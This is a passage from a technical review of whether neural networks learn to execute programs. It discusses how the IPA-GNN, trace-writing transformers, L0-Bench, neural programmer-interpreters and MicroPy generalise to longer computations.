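The IPA-GNN usually takes fewer steps than the program does. Each layer is one step, and Bieber and colleagues gave the network enough layers to go through each loop body twice. The program at the start of this section has a trace of 36 steps, but their formula allows only 13: two to reach the loop, five for each of two passes and one to leave. However well it has been trained, the network can't follow this trace to the end.

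Bieber and colleagues explain that they chose this restriction to force the network to learn shortcuts, so that it can predict the result in the steps allowed. In one program they show, the true trace enters the loop body seven times, while the network's pointer goes through it only once, even though the layers allowed two passes.

For a loop that only adds a constant, a formula like x + 2n would give the result. The example program is harder because its `if` depends on a last digit that changes from pass to pass, so the network would have to learn the combined effect of the whole loop for different starting values. Bieber and colleagues show where the pointer goes, but they don't analyse how the network calculates the answer.

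A network can skip steps and still have learned the semantics. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, may replace a loop with a formula as long as the formula always gives the same result as the loop. If the IPA-GNN's shortcuts were equally reliable, we could reasonably say that it had learned what loops do, even though it doesn't execute them one pass at a time. In the OECS's terms, it would have outcome compositionality, and whether it had process compositionality would depend on the level of description.

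The network's accuracy of 62.1% shows that its methods are not very reliable. No loop in the test has more passes than the longest loops in training, so the test doesn't check the shortcuts where they would be most likely to fail. A better test would raise a loop's counter from 7 to 40 and change little else in the program's text, or put an unfamiliar combination of statements into the loop body. A network with a separate rule for each familiar kind of loop should do much worse on such a test than one with a general method.

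In this experiment, therefore, success on longer programs is not enough to show that a model is right for the right reasons. The IPA-GNN did not answer by recalling stored programs, and what it learned about statements and branches carried over to much longer programs better than what the other networks learned. But the limit on layers prevented it from executing most programs with loops step by step, so whatever it learned about loops must be something other than step-by-step execution.

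### Runtime errors in human-written programs

Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs with External Resource Descriptions*, adapted the IPA-GNN to 2.4 million Python programs submitted to programming competitions. The network predicts whether a program will fail when it runs and, if so, with which kind of error. They extended the network to as many as 174 steps and let the pointer jump to an error node.

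They put all submissions to the same problem on the same side of the split, so a network could not succeed by recognising a near-copy of a training program. They did not hold out longer programs, so the results provide little evidence about length generalisation. About half of the test programs run without an error. The adapted network, with its error node, got 68.7% right, compared with 66.1% for an LSTM and 63.6% for a transformer. When the networks also received a description of the program's input, the scores were 71.6%, 68.1% and 67.3%. The interpreter-like design still helped, but by far less than on the generated programs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

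The error node provides some evidence that the pointer often follows something like the real execution. Training included the kind of error but never its location, yet the best version of the network identified the correct line in 68.8% of the programs with errors, compared with 48.9% for the best transformer.

The network can predict the right kind of error but attribute it to the wrong line. In one example from the paper, a program fails because it reads past the end of a list inside a loop. A version of the network correctly predicted this kind of error, but attributed most of the error to the line `res = 0`, which comes before the loop and doesn't use the list.

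## Program trace generation, 2025: transformers that write out every step

Bieber and colleagues' network had too few layers to follow most loops to the end. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, avoided that limit by training small transformers to write out the complete execution trace. One transformer got 99.0% of traces with 90 to 103 steps entirely right, but only 14.2% of traces with 172 to 300 steps. Another, which differs only in how it handles position in the text, got 98.3% of the shorter traces and 93.5% of the longer ones entirely right.

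### The limit on answering at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, using the previous layer's results. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out before it answers. Sun's networks have 12 layers, whether the program runs for 10 steps or 10,000.

A transformer can still do some long calculations in a fixed number of layers by combining steps, as in the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues studied. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a transformer can in theory add up a list of any length with the same number of layers. Most theorists believe that it can't do the same when multiplying a chain of matrices. A transformer that can't predict the result of a long execution in one go may therefore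 have learned what every statement does, and fail only because it has too few layers to apply what it learned.

The limit doesn't explain every failure, however. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add numbers without writing anything down first, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't reliably handle more than six numbers, far fewer than the theory allows.

Writing out the steps removes the limit. After producing a symbol, the network reads it back as input and runs through all its layers again. Sun's longest test traces average 2,402 symbols, so a 12-layer network can apply up to 12 × 2,402 = 28,824 layers in sequence while writing a trace of that length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) notes that transformers with unlimited room for intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation that a computer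 can. This means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### Scratchpads

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) called the space where a model writes its intermediate results a scratchpad. For addition, the models wrote each column's digit and carry. For a program, they wrote each line as it ran, followed by the values of the variables.

After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums. Among models with a scratchpad, larger ones succeeded more often. On short programs adapted from Bieber and colleagues' dataset, a model with 137 billion parameters got 20% right when it answered directly and 41.5% when it wrote the trace first.

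Traces also give a model more to learn from, which might have explained the improvement. To check this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad, trained them further to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the earlier training. The models apparently needed the scratchpad while answering, which Liu and colleagues' experiment could not show.

A model still has to learn to write useful traces. After training on only 374 tasks, the large model solved 5.1% of test tasks on human-written programs by writing traces and 10.3% by answering directly. With far more traces to train on, it solved 26.6% by writing traces, and 41.9% of its individual traces had no mistakes.

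### Easy steps in unfamiliar amounts

Sun kept every step as easy as possible. The programs are Python functions made of assignments, `if` and `while` blocks, and statements that add an item to the end of a list or remove the last one. Arithmetic consists of adding or subtracting 1, comparisons use only `==` and `!=`, and no loop contains another. Here is a function in this style:

```
L1  def function(x, lst_y, cond_z):
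L2      if cond_z:
L3          lst_y.append(x)
L4      x = x + 1
L5      lst_y.pop()
L6      return
```

If x is 4, `lst_y` is [7,2] and `cond_z` is True, the network has to write:

```
L2,
L3,lst_y:[7,2,4]
L4,x:5
L5,lst_y:[7,2]
L6,
```

If `cond_z` is False, L4 has to follow L2 directly. Sun counted a trace as correct only if every step was right. The networks continued from their own output, without teacher forcing.

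The training programs had 5 to 40 lines, 5 to 103 trace steps, up to 10 variables and lists of 5 to 10 numbers. Each test then extended one of these ranges. Sun compared ten transformer designs with about 154 million parameters each, training every design from ten random seeds. These are five of them:

| | 90–103 steps (familiar) | Lists of 10–15 numbers | 10–50 variables | 121–142 steps | 172–300 steps | 40–60 lines |
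|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 99.0% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 14.2% | 46.5% |
| RoPE | 92.6% | 65.5% | 92.9% | 78.5% | 3.9% | 40.8% |
| ALiBi | 96.8% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 39.5% | 50.8% |
| NaPE | 98.3% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 57.4% |
| NoPE + Canon | 100.0% | 58.0% | 98.4% | 95.3% | 35.3% | 64.8% |

The first four names are ways of handling position. Canon adds a small convolution that mixes each symbol's representation with those of the symbols just before it. Adding Canon improved NoPE's score on longer programs but lowered its score on longer lists by 32 points, so the score on one OOD test is again a poor predictor of the score on another.

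No design got more than 65% of the longer programs right. Their traces have at most 103 steps, as in training, so the extra errors didn't come from running longer. The network has to find the next line in a longer text, and Sun notes that longer programs also tend to branch more. The split doesn't isolate program length perfectly, because the network also has to write more at each step. Traces in the split average 1,279 symbols, compared with 1,052 for the familiar traces of 90 to 103 steps.

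The training programs ended no later than line 40, so without a change to the training data, the networks would not have learned to use the number 41, and every one would have scored zero on this split. Sun therefore started the line numbering at a random higher number in half of the training examples. Without this change, a tester might have concluded that transformers can't execute longer programs at all, when the cause was an unfamiliar line number. The position numbers in COGS caused a similar problem.

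Even with the adjustment, accuracy on longer programs improved much more slowly during training than accuracy on the other splits. All designs trained for the same number of steps, which was enough to produce nearly perfect traces of familiar programs, so the scores in the last column may partly reflect when training stopped.

### Finding the latest value and the next line

To write `L4,x:5`, the network has to find line 4 of the program and the latest value of x in the text before it. Line 4 may be far back, and the latest value of x may follow many outdated ones.

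Attention heads do this searching by scoring how well each earlier symbol matches a query, then converting the scores into weights. NoPE ("no position encoding") adds no information about position to the scores. The network can still get some information about order, because each symbol can draw only on the symbols before it.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers the score of distant symbols:

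score = match − m × distance

Each layer of Sun's networks has 16 heads, with slopes m from about 0.71 down to 1/256. These slopes favour recent entries, which helps in finding the latest value of x, but they also make the program text hard to attend to, because attention weights grow exponentially with the score. Even for the head with the smallest slope, a distance of 1,052 symbols, the average trace length in the familiar test, divides the weight by about 60. A distance of 2,402 symbols, the average in the longest test, divides it by about 12,000.

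NaPE combines ALiBi and NoPE. Half of the heads keep their ALiBi slopes, and the half with the smallest slopes have them set to 0, so they work as in NoPE. Some heads can therefore favour recent values while others search the whole program equally well at any distance. This would explain why NaPE does so much better than either scheme alone on the longest traces, but Sun didn't examine what the individual heads do.

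The first half of this explanation has some theoretical support. Jiang and colleagues study C-RASP, a small formal language based on counting. According to one conjecture, C-RASP can express every string-recognition task on which transformers generalise to longer inputs. It can't express the flip-flop task, which requires checking what the latest relevant symbol was while ignoring everything after it. Looking up the current value of x in a trace is a similar problem. C-RASP has no equivalent of ALiBi's steadily growing bias towards recent symbols, so the theory is more useful for explaining why NoPE fails than for determining what NaPE can do.

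### How much failure to expect from length alone

Some decline on longer traces is unavoidable. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

whole-trace accuracy for n steps = pⁿ

We can estimate p, the chance of getting a single step right, from the familiar traces and use it to predict accuracy on longer ones. NoPE was correct on 99.0% of traces with 90 to 103 steps. Using the midpoint of 96.5 steps, we get p = 0.99^(1/96.5), or about 99.99%. The midpoint of the longest test is 236 steps, so the predicted accuracy is 0.99^(236/96.5), or about 97.6%.

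| | 121–142 steps, predicted | Observed | 172–300 steps, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 98.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 14.2% |
| RoPE | 90.1% | 78.5% | 82.9% | 3.9% |
| ALiBi | 95.7% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 39.5% |
| NaPE | 97.7% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 93.5% |

NaPE comes close to both predictions, but NoPE does not. We would expect NaPE's result from a network that applies the same rules about equally well early and late in a trace. Using the midpoints makes little difference, because even if every trace in the last test had 300 steps, the prediction for NoPE would be 97%.

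The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, which is unlikely to be exactly true, since some programs are probably harder than others. But uneven difficulty can't explain NoPE's result, because it makes accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a network that always fails on 1% of programs and never on the rest would score 99% at every length.

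NoPE's errors must therefore become more frequent as traces get longer. If the error rate depends only on the position in the trace, the three NoPE scores imply a rate of about 0.01% per step up to step 97, 0.2% from step 97 to step 132, and 1.8% from step 132 to step 236. Longer traces may also contain larger numbers or longer lists, because their loops run more times, but these can't be the main obstacle in themselves, since NaPE handles the same traces.

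These scores don't show whether NoPE's error rate rises gradually or the network breaks down at a certain point. A tester would have to report where the first error occurs to distinguish the two.

### L0-Bench: the same task for large models

Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) had already built a similar benchmark for large language models, *L0-Reasoning Bench*. They gave 20 models a program, four correct traces of that program on other inputs, and a new input to trace. They measured how often the whole trace was correct and how many steps a model completed before its first error.

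L0-Bench groups the traces by length, with averages of 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. We can use each model's score on the shortest group to predict its score on the longest:

| | 13 steps | 246 steps, predicted | 246 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.8% | 80% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 98.6% | 77% | 87.8% |
| o1 | 96.6% | 52% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 6% | 69.0% |
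| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 77.2% | under 1% | 54.0% |

Most of these models did far better than the formula predicts, so their errors can't be independent events with the same probability at every step. One likely reason is that long traces are mostly repeated passes through the same loop. A model that has traced the first pass correctly can use its own output as another example for the next.

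The formula greatly overestimates o3-mini's performance. Sun and colleagues report that o3-mini and GPT-4o often leave out the last check of a `while` condition before a loop ends. This error can occur once per loop rather than at every step, so a 13-step trace offers few chances to make it. In the loop program at the start of this report, leaving out the last check would make the trace wrong, but the output would still be 11. Under whole-trace accuracy, a model can therefore fail for not keeping to the required format even if it correctly works out what the program does. Other errors were more serious, such as losing or repeating items when copying a list, or misjudging a simple comparison and taking the wrong branch.

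The four example traces make success harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues removed the program from the prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model still got some traces right by inferring the steps from the examples. When the examples came from other programs, accuracy fell. A high score in the standard setup may therefore come partly from imitating the examples. Even a model that traces programs correctly without examples may rely on what symbols usually mean, which is why PLSemanticsBench changes their meanings.

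QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, got 86.6% of traces right when it reasoned informally before writing the trace and 23.3% when it did not. It wrote out every step in both cases.

### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

An error rate may rise because a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Errors occurring close together don't establish this, because a hard passage may have caused them all. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and no response removed it. Such records can show that an error persisted, but not whether it made new ones more likely.

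Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

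Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level even after a perfect history, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and the largest were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model tends to continue the pattern in its text, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. The same tendency could explain why models do well on the repeated loops of L0-Bench.

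Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. With reasoning, models could also add many more numbers in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432.

A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model process 400 records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, correctly adding 1 each time. Reminding the model of the exact count before each record corrected the numbering within two steps.

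Meanwhile, the same model became worse at recognising records it had already processed: its error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A single score for the whole task would have hidden the difference. Serval also notes that a falling share of error-free runs doesn't show that the error rate is rising, because the share also falls when the rate is constant. Telling the two apart requires measuring the error rate at each step.

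### Losing the place in a procedure

It helps to separate each step of a program into choosing the next line and updating the variables. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) does this for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The model's training included traces from over 120 million functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). Rahmani's test programs reshuffle the values of five variables line by line for 8 to 128 steps.

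When the model wrote the whole trace itself, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left the model to update the variables, it still got 90% of final states right after 128 steps. The model usually failed by writing a line that wasn't next in the program, then updating the variables correctly for that line. From the final state alone, it would have seemed that the model couldn't keep track of the values. These programs have no loops or branches, so the next line is always the one below, but a program of 128 steps is also 128 lines long. Sun's networks had a similar difficulty with longer programs.

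In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next. In seven long runs, the model lost its place and skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, a pattern that independent errors would not produce.

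The model produced the correct code in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. Pai and Xian compare this with the 14% that pⁿ gives for 196 steps at an assumed per-step accuracy of 99%. But a per-step accuracy of about 99.75% would give 62%. The comparison also leaves out 71 runs that never produced a code. If those count as failures, the model succeeded in 20% of runs.

Incomplete answers also complicate the results of *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures with every step written out in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Models often gave no answer, answered too early or wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the previous one.

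Calculating p from these averages would be a mistake, because they combine strong models that keep succeeding with weak ones that fail from the start. The 63% accuracy at 5 steps, for example, would predict an accuracy below 0.1% at 95 steps. Some long procedures also need little calculation. In the tests that only multiply numbers between 0 and 1, the result will usually round to 0.000 after enough steps, much as multiplying by zero resets v0 in Bieber and colleagues' programs.

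### One step at a time

If a long history causes many of the errors, one remedy is to remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a separate language model call for each move, and each call included only the information needed for that move.

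The system also repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99% and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. At k = 4, the chance is 99%. Both figures again assume independent errors, and voting wouldn't help if the model got a certain position wrong nearly every time. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers with suspicious formatting partly to avoid such shared errors. Their system made all the moves without a mistake.

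*LEAD* (2026) compared shortening a model's history with giving it one isolated step at a time, and found that isolating the steps improved the reliability of long executions more. This suggests that many failures on long procedures come from having to handle the whole procedure at once, even when the model can perform each step.

Ordinary software divided Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle into calls and passed the state from one to the next, so the model never had to keep track of where it was in a million moves. Their result is strong evidence that the model can apply the rules to one position after another, but it doesn't show that the model can manage a long execution by itself. MicroPy, a 2026 project, applies bounded context to program execution, which makes it possible to ask whether a network has learned a finite set of rules that work at any length.

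## MicroPy, 2026: learning a finite set of execution rules

The length of a computation should matter much less if every step resembles a step the network was trained on. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, used this idea to train an LSTM on procedures such as addition and sorting. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, added recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. This let them prove that their trained networks were correct at every length. MicroPy applies the same idea to a whole programming language.

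### Learning procedures from traces

A neural programmer-interpreter (NPI) works on a scratch pad outside its LSTM network and uses pointers to mark its current positions there. At each step, the LSTM receives the values under the pointers and a list of numbers that identifies the current procedure. It then calls another procedure, moves a pointer, writes a value or returns. A call stack saves the LSTM's state while a called procedure runs and restores it afterwards.

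Reed and de Freitas trained the neural programmer-interpreter (NPI) on full execution traces, which contain much more information than pairs of inputs and outputs. A single network learned 21 procedures. An NPI trained on sums of up to 20 digits correctly computed every sum they tried, up to 3,000 digits. An NPI trained to sort arrays of up to 20 numbers could sort longer ones, but began to fail at about 60 numbers, where its pointers took the wrong number of steps across the array.

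### A proof from one array

The sorting procedure was bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through an array, comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. In the original version, one procedure carries out a whole sweep in a loop. The LSTM carries its state from one comparison to the next, so by the fiftieth comparison it may be in a state that never occurred in training.

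Cai and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the training traces, so that each step of a sweep calls the next:

```
sweep step:
    if the right pointer is inside the array:
        compare the two numbers and swap them if necessary
        move both pointers one place to the right
        sweep step
```

Every call starts with the LSTM's state set to zero, so the fiftieth comparison starts from exactly the same state as the first. Cai and colleagues also made the return of the pointers and the repetition of sweeps recursive. They trained networks with and without recursion on three arrays, two with seven numbers and one with six:

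| Array length | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

The proof that the recursive network sorts every array has four steps:

1. The LSTM's state is zero at the start of each call, so its outputs depend only on what it observes during that call.
2. In this version of the task, the network observes four yes-or-no facts: whether the left number is no larger than the right one, whether each of the two pointers is inside the array, and whether enough sweeps have taken place. A call has only a few steps, so only a finite set V of observation sequences can occur.
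3. For every sequence i in V, the network M chooses the same next step as the correct program P, or M(i) = P(i). Cai and colleagues checked this by running the network.
4. Sorting an array of any length produces only sequences from V. The network therefore takes the same steps as the correct program throughout.

One array of ten numbers was enough to produce every sequence in V. If V is complete, sorting that array with every step correct therefore proves more than sorting any number of random arrays. Cai and colleagues reasoned about the correct program to establish that V is complete.

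The proof also depends on how much of the task the network has to do. Here, ordinary code compares the numbers and gives the network the result. When the network received the numbers themselves, V became so large that a verification set was much harder to construct. For addition, where the network handles the digits itself, the check required 20,181 problems.

Addition also shows why a proof is useful. After training on sums of at most three digits, the networks with and without recursion both got every tested sum right, up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive one has a proof. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) note in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that the Neural GPU also did well on long random sums but later failed on long chains of carries. A recursive NPI writes each carry on its scratch pad, so a long chain is only a series of ordinary steps.

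### From single procedures to a language

An NPI stores each procedure as a learned list of numbers instead of reading program text, and the proof has to check every procedure separately. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, objected that such a proof can't show that a network interprets programs in general, because there may be infinitely many procedures to check. Their network's core interprets only four templates: a sequence, a condition and two kinds of recursion. Other components fill in the templates, which combine into an unlimited number of programs.

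Transformers pose a further problem because they have no running state to reset and can attend to everything in their text. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by hiding the list items that a sorting procedure had already handled. After training on lists of up to eight numbers, their network sorted lists of 100 without error, while an ordinary transformer got under 10% right.

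Xu and colleagues combined a finite set of rules with a way of removing old text. They designed MicroPy so that a standard transformer could read the definitions of any program and execute it one small step at a time. MicroPy has procedures, conditions and objects with attributes that can change, and it can express any computation. It has no built-in arithmetic or loops. Numbers are chains of objects that each hold one bit, and repetition comes from procedures that call themselves. In more familiar notation, the program for copying a number is:

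```
copy_bits(b1, b2):
    set b2.value to b1.value
    if b1 has a next bit:
        copy_bits(b1.next, b2.next)
```

Each step of an execution is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval finds a definition, a variable's value, or an attribute's latest value. A rewrite simplifies an expression. For example, `If(e1, e2, e3)` becomes `e2` if `e1` is true and `e3` if it isn't. There are finitely many kinds of each, so a network that performed all of them correctly could run any MicroPy program that fits in its context.

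### Deleting finished work

The old text disappears through a rule from Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*. The model writes three markers: one that opens a piece of work, one that separates the work from its result, and one that closes it. With ⟨, → and ⟩ standing for these markers, the rule is:

```
earlier text ⟨ work → result ⟩   becomes   earlier text result
```

So `2 × ⟨ 3 + 4 → 7 ⟩` becomes `2 × 7`. Ordinary software makes the deletion, but the model selects the subproblem and computes its result. By contrast, software divided up the task in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle.

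With this rule, the length of the text depends on how much information the computation needs at once, not on how many steps it has taken. Yang and colleagues tested it on logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" conditions. For formulas with ten variables, the longest text fell from 151,661 symbols to 649. A result may also start a new call. When a procedure's last action is to call itself, the new call can then replace the finished one, so repetition doesn't make the stack of unfinished calls grow.

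Xu and colleagues illustrate an execution with the expression `foo(bar(obj1))`, where `foo` and `bar` both return their argument unchanged. MicroPy gives each part of the program a name:

```
Exp1 = bar(obj1)
Exp2 = foo(Exp1)
Exp3 = look up x      (the body of foo)
Exp4 = look up x      (the body of bar)
```

The lines below show the unfinished work at successive points. They leave out the definitions, which stay in the text throughout, and the lists of attribute changes, which are empty here. Some lines combine several small steps.

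```
 1  Exp2
 2  foo(Exp1)
 3  foo(Exp1), argument: Exp1
 4  foo(Exp1), argument: bar(obj1)
 5  foo(Exp1), argument: with x = obj1, Exp4
 6  foo(Exp1), argument: with x = obj1, look up x
 7  foo(Exp1), argument: with x = obj1, obj1
 8  foo(Exp1), argument: obj1
 9  with x = obj1, Exp3
10  with x = obj1, look up x
11  with x = obj1, obj1
12  obj1
```

Between lines 1 and 2, a retrieval replaces `Exp2` with its definition. `foo` needs the value of its argument, so the model pauses `foo` and evaluates `Exp1` first. By line 5, it has found the definition of `bar` and recorded that `x` stands for `obj1` inside this call. Once the call has produced a value, the rule deletes this record, leaving only the result in line 8. The model then evaluates the call to `foo` in the same way.

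When the model looks up x in line 10, the x that belonged to `bar` is already gone, whereas Sun's networks had to search past outdated values. MicroPy doesn't remove that difficulty entirely, because nested calls each keep their own x until they finish, and the model has to use the innermost one. Attribute changes can also build up into long lists.

### Training on steps and testing on programs

Xu and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer with 59.5 million parameters on about 500 billion symbols, all from two automatic generators. The model uses RoPE, a position-encoding scheme that did badly on Sun's longest traces.

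One generator writes random programs, which do nothing useful, and turns the steps of their traces into training examples. Xu and colleagues capped these programs at 128 trace lines. The other generator builds a program whose execution reaches a chosen situation, such as a variable lookup in an `If` condition two procedure calls deep, and uses only the step taken there. This provides training examples of situations that random programs seldom produce.

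The 252 test programs carry out six human-written tasks. Two of these concern SAT, the problem of setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One checks a proposed solution and the other searches for one.

| Task | Programs | Longest trace | Longest text at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 9 | 422 lines | 725 symbols |
| Flipping bits | 9 | 572 lines | 774 symbols |
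| Addition | 9 | 2,365 lines | 1,514 symbols |
| Multiplication | 9 | 7,552 lines | 2,197 symbols |
| Checking a SAT solution | 36 | 628 lines | 1,398 symbols |
| Solving SAT | 180 | 5,020 lines | 2,091 symbols |

The network got 100% of symbols right on every task. The programs within a task share the same procedures and differ in their inputs. Each bit task has nine programs covering numbers from 2 to 10 bits, apparently one per length, so it tests few of the possible sums or products.

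Xu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 MicroPy's source code and asked it to predict 996 of the test steps. The model wrote its own version of the interpreter and predicted 72.6% of the steps exactly. Its errors came from differences between its interpreter and the real one, so the score measures how closely the model reproduced MicroPy's trace format, not whether it could work out what the programs compute.

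### Why exactly 100% matters

The test consisted of 224,708 separate steps, scored with teacher forcing. Teacher forcing made the 2014 scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't cause that problem when the score is perfect.

Suppose the network now runs one of the tested programs by itself, always writing the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. It starts from the same text as in the test, so it writes the same correct first symbol. The text before the second symbol is then also the same as in the test, so the second symbol is correct too, and the same holds for every later symbol. The network's own trace is therefore identical to the correct one, and whole-trace accuracy on the 252 programs is also 100%.

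A slightly lower score would not support this conclusion. If errors were independent, a network that got 99.9% of steps right would correctly complete a 7,552-line trace about once in 2,000 attempts. The argument also applies only to programs whose steps were all in the test. *Can You Train a Computer?*, by the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, describes a similar experiment with a 4.9-million-parameter transformer trained on single steps of SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The transformer got all of about 3,700 held-out steps right, but it made mistakes on some of about 800 runs of programs it had never seen executed in full. Its accuracy on those runs was above 99.5%.

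The perfect score on MicroPy's larger test still doesn't rule out rare errors on other programs. If the steps were independent samples, a model that got 1 in 75,000 steps wrong would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test of this size. The same model would have about a 10% chance of making an error on a new program with 7,552 steps. The real uncertainty is greater, because the test programs repeat the same few procedures many times.

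### New programs made of familiar steps

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | random | human-written algorithms |
| Trace length | at most 128 lines | up to 7,552 lines |
| Kinds of step | every kind the designers planned for | the same kinds, in different proportions |
| Text at each step | at most 4,096 symbols | at most 2,197 symbols |

The first two rows contain real novelty. The lookup table and the five-pass network from the first example would fail this test. The formula network would also fail, because it cannot write the intermediate steps. The MicroPy network writes each change in the computation, so a correct trace is direct evidence that it carried out the computation step by step, at the level of description of MicroPy's rules.

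The last two rows contain much less. A single step looks much the same in multiplying two numbers as in running a random program, though the tasks as a whole are very different. Replacing a variable with its value, for example, doesn't depend on whether the program is multiplying. In CFQ's terms, the programs are new compounds of familiar atoms. The longest trace is about 60 times as long as the training cap, but as Xu and colleagues point out, the network never has to process a text longer than its training allowed. Sun's networks did have to process longer texts, and their accuracy fell.

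The result is still nontrivial, because a conventional interpreter also runs long programs by repeating a few rules. Xu and colleagues deliberately designed the task so that a transformer could do the same, and the result is partly due to that design, just as Bieber and colleagues' result was partly due to their interpreter-like architecture. But the network has more to learn in MicroPy. It has to choose the branch, find the next expression and keep the unfinished calls in order, whereas Bieber and colleagues' instruction-pointer network received a ready-made control-flow graph.

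A network could still pass by learning a separate rule for each kind of situation in its training data. To find out how general its rules are, a tester has to give it a kind of step that wasn't in that data.

### When training leaves out a kind of step

Xu and colleagues give two examples of this, from networks trained on less complete data. In the first, a program had built up a long list of attribute changes, and the network had to merge two lists into one with 52 entries, longer than anything it had written in a single training step. It copied the first 107 symbols correctly, then wrote `obj182` instead of `obj47`, and got the remaining 200 or so symbols right. The correct name was in the text just before, but it wasn't among the network's ten most likely choices.

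The second example involves procedures without arguments, which never appeared in that network's training data. On a program that called such a procedure, the network made seven errors in 3,544 steps, all around these calls, and those errors made the whole program fail. Under MicroPy's rules, a call with no arguments is no harder than a call with one, because there is no argument to record.

These networks had evidently learned rules that depended on their training examples, rather than how to copy a list of any length or handle any number of arguments. The SUBLEQ transformer's errors suggest the same, since almost all of them were mistakes in copying memory cells that should have stayed the same. But the MicroPy examples are single cases, and Xu and colleagues don't say how many calls without arguments the network handled correctly.

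The designers had anticipated these gaps and included both long lists and calls without arguments in the final network's training data, and the network got both examples right. This is a sensible way to build a reliable interpreter, but success on these cases doesn't show how the network would handle kinds of step that the designers didn't think of. Xu and colleagues say that its behaviour on those remains unmeasured. A tester could withhold from training, for example, all procedures with more than three arguments, or every attribute lookup inside a condition, and score those steps separately.

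A random test may not reveal such a gap. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers that they could convert into readable Python code. One transformer, trained to count how often each value occurs in a list, got every list in a random test right but answered six for a list of seven 4s. Its code counted to seven correctly, but it couldn't output seven because no training example had required that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained transformers got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

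### One training run and no proof

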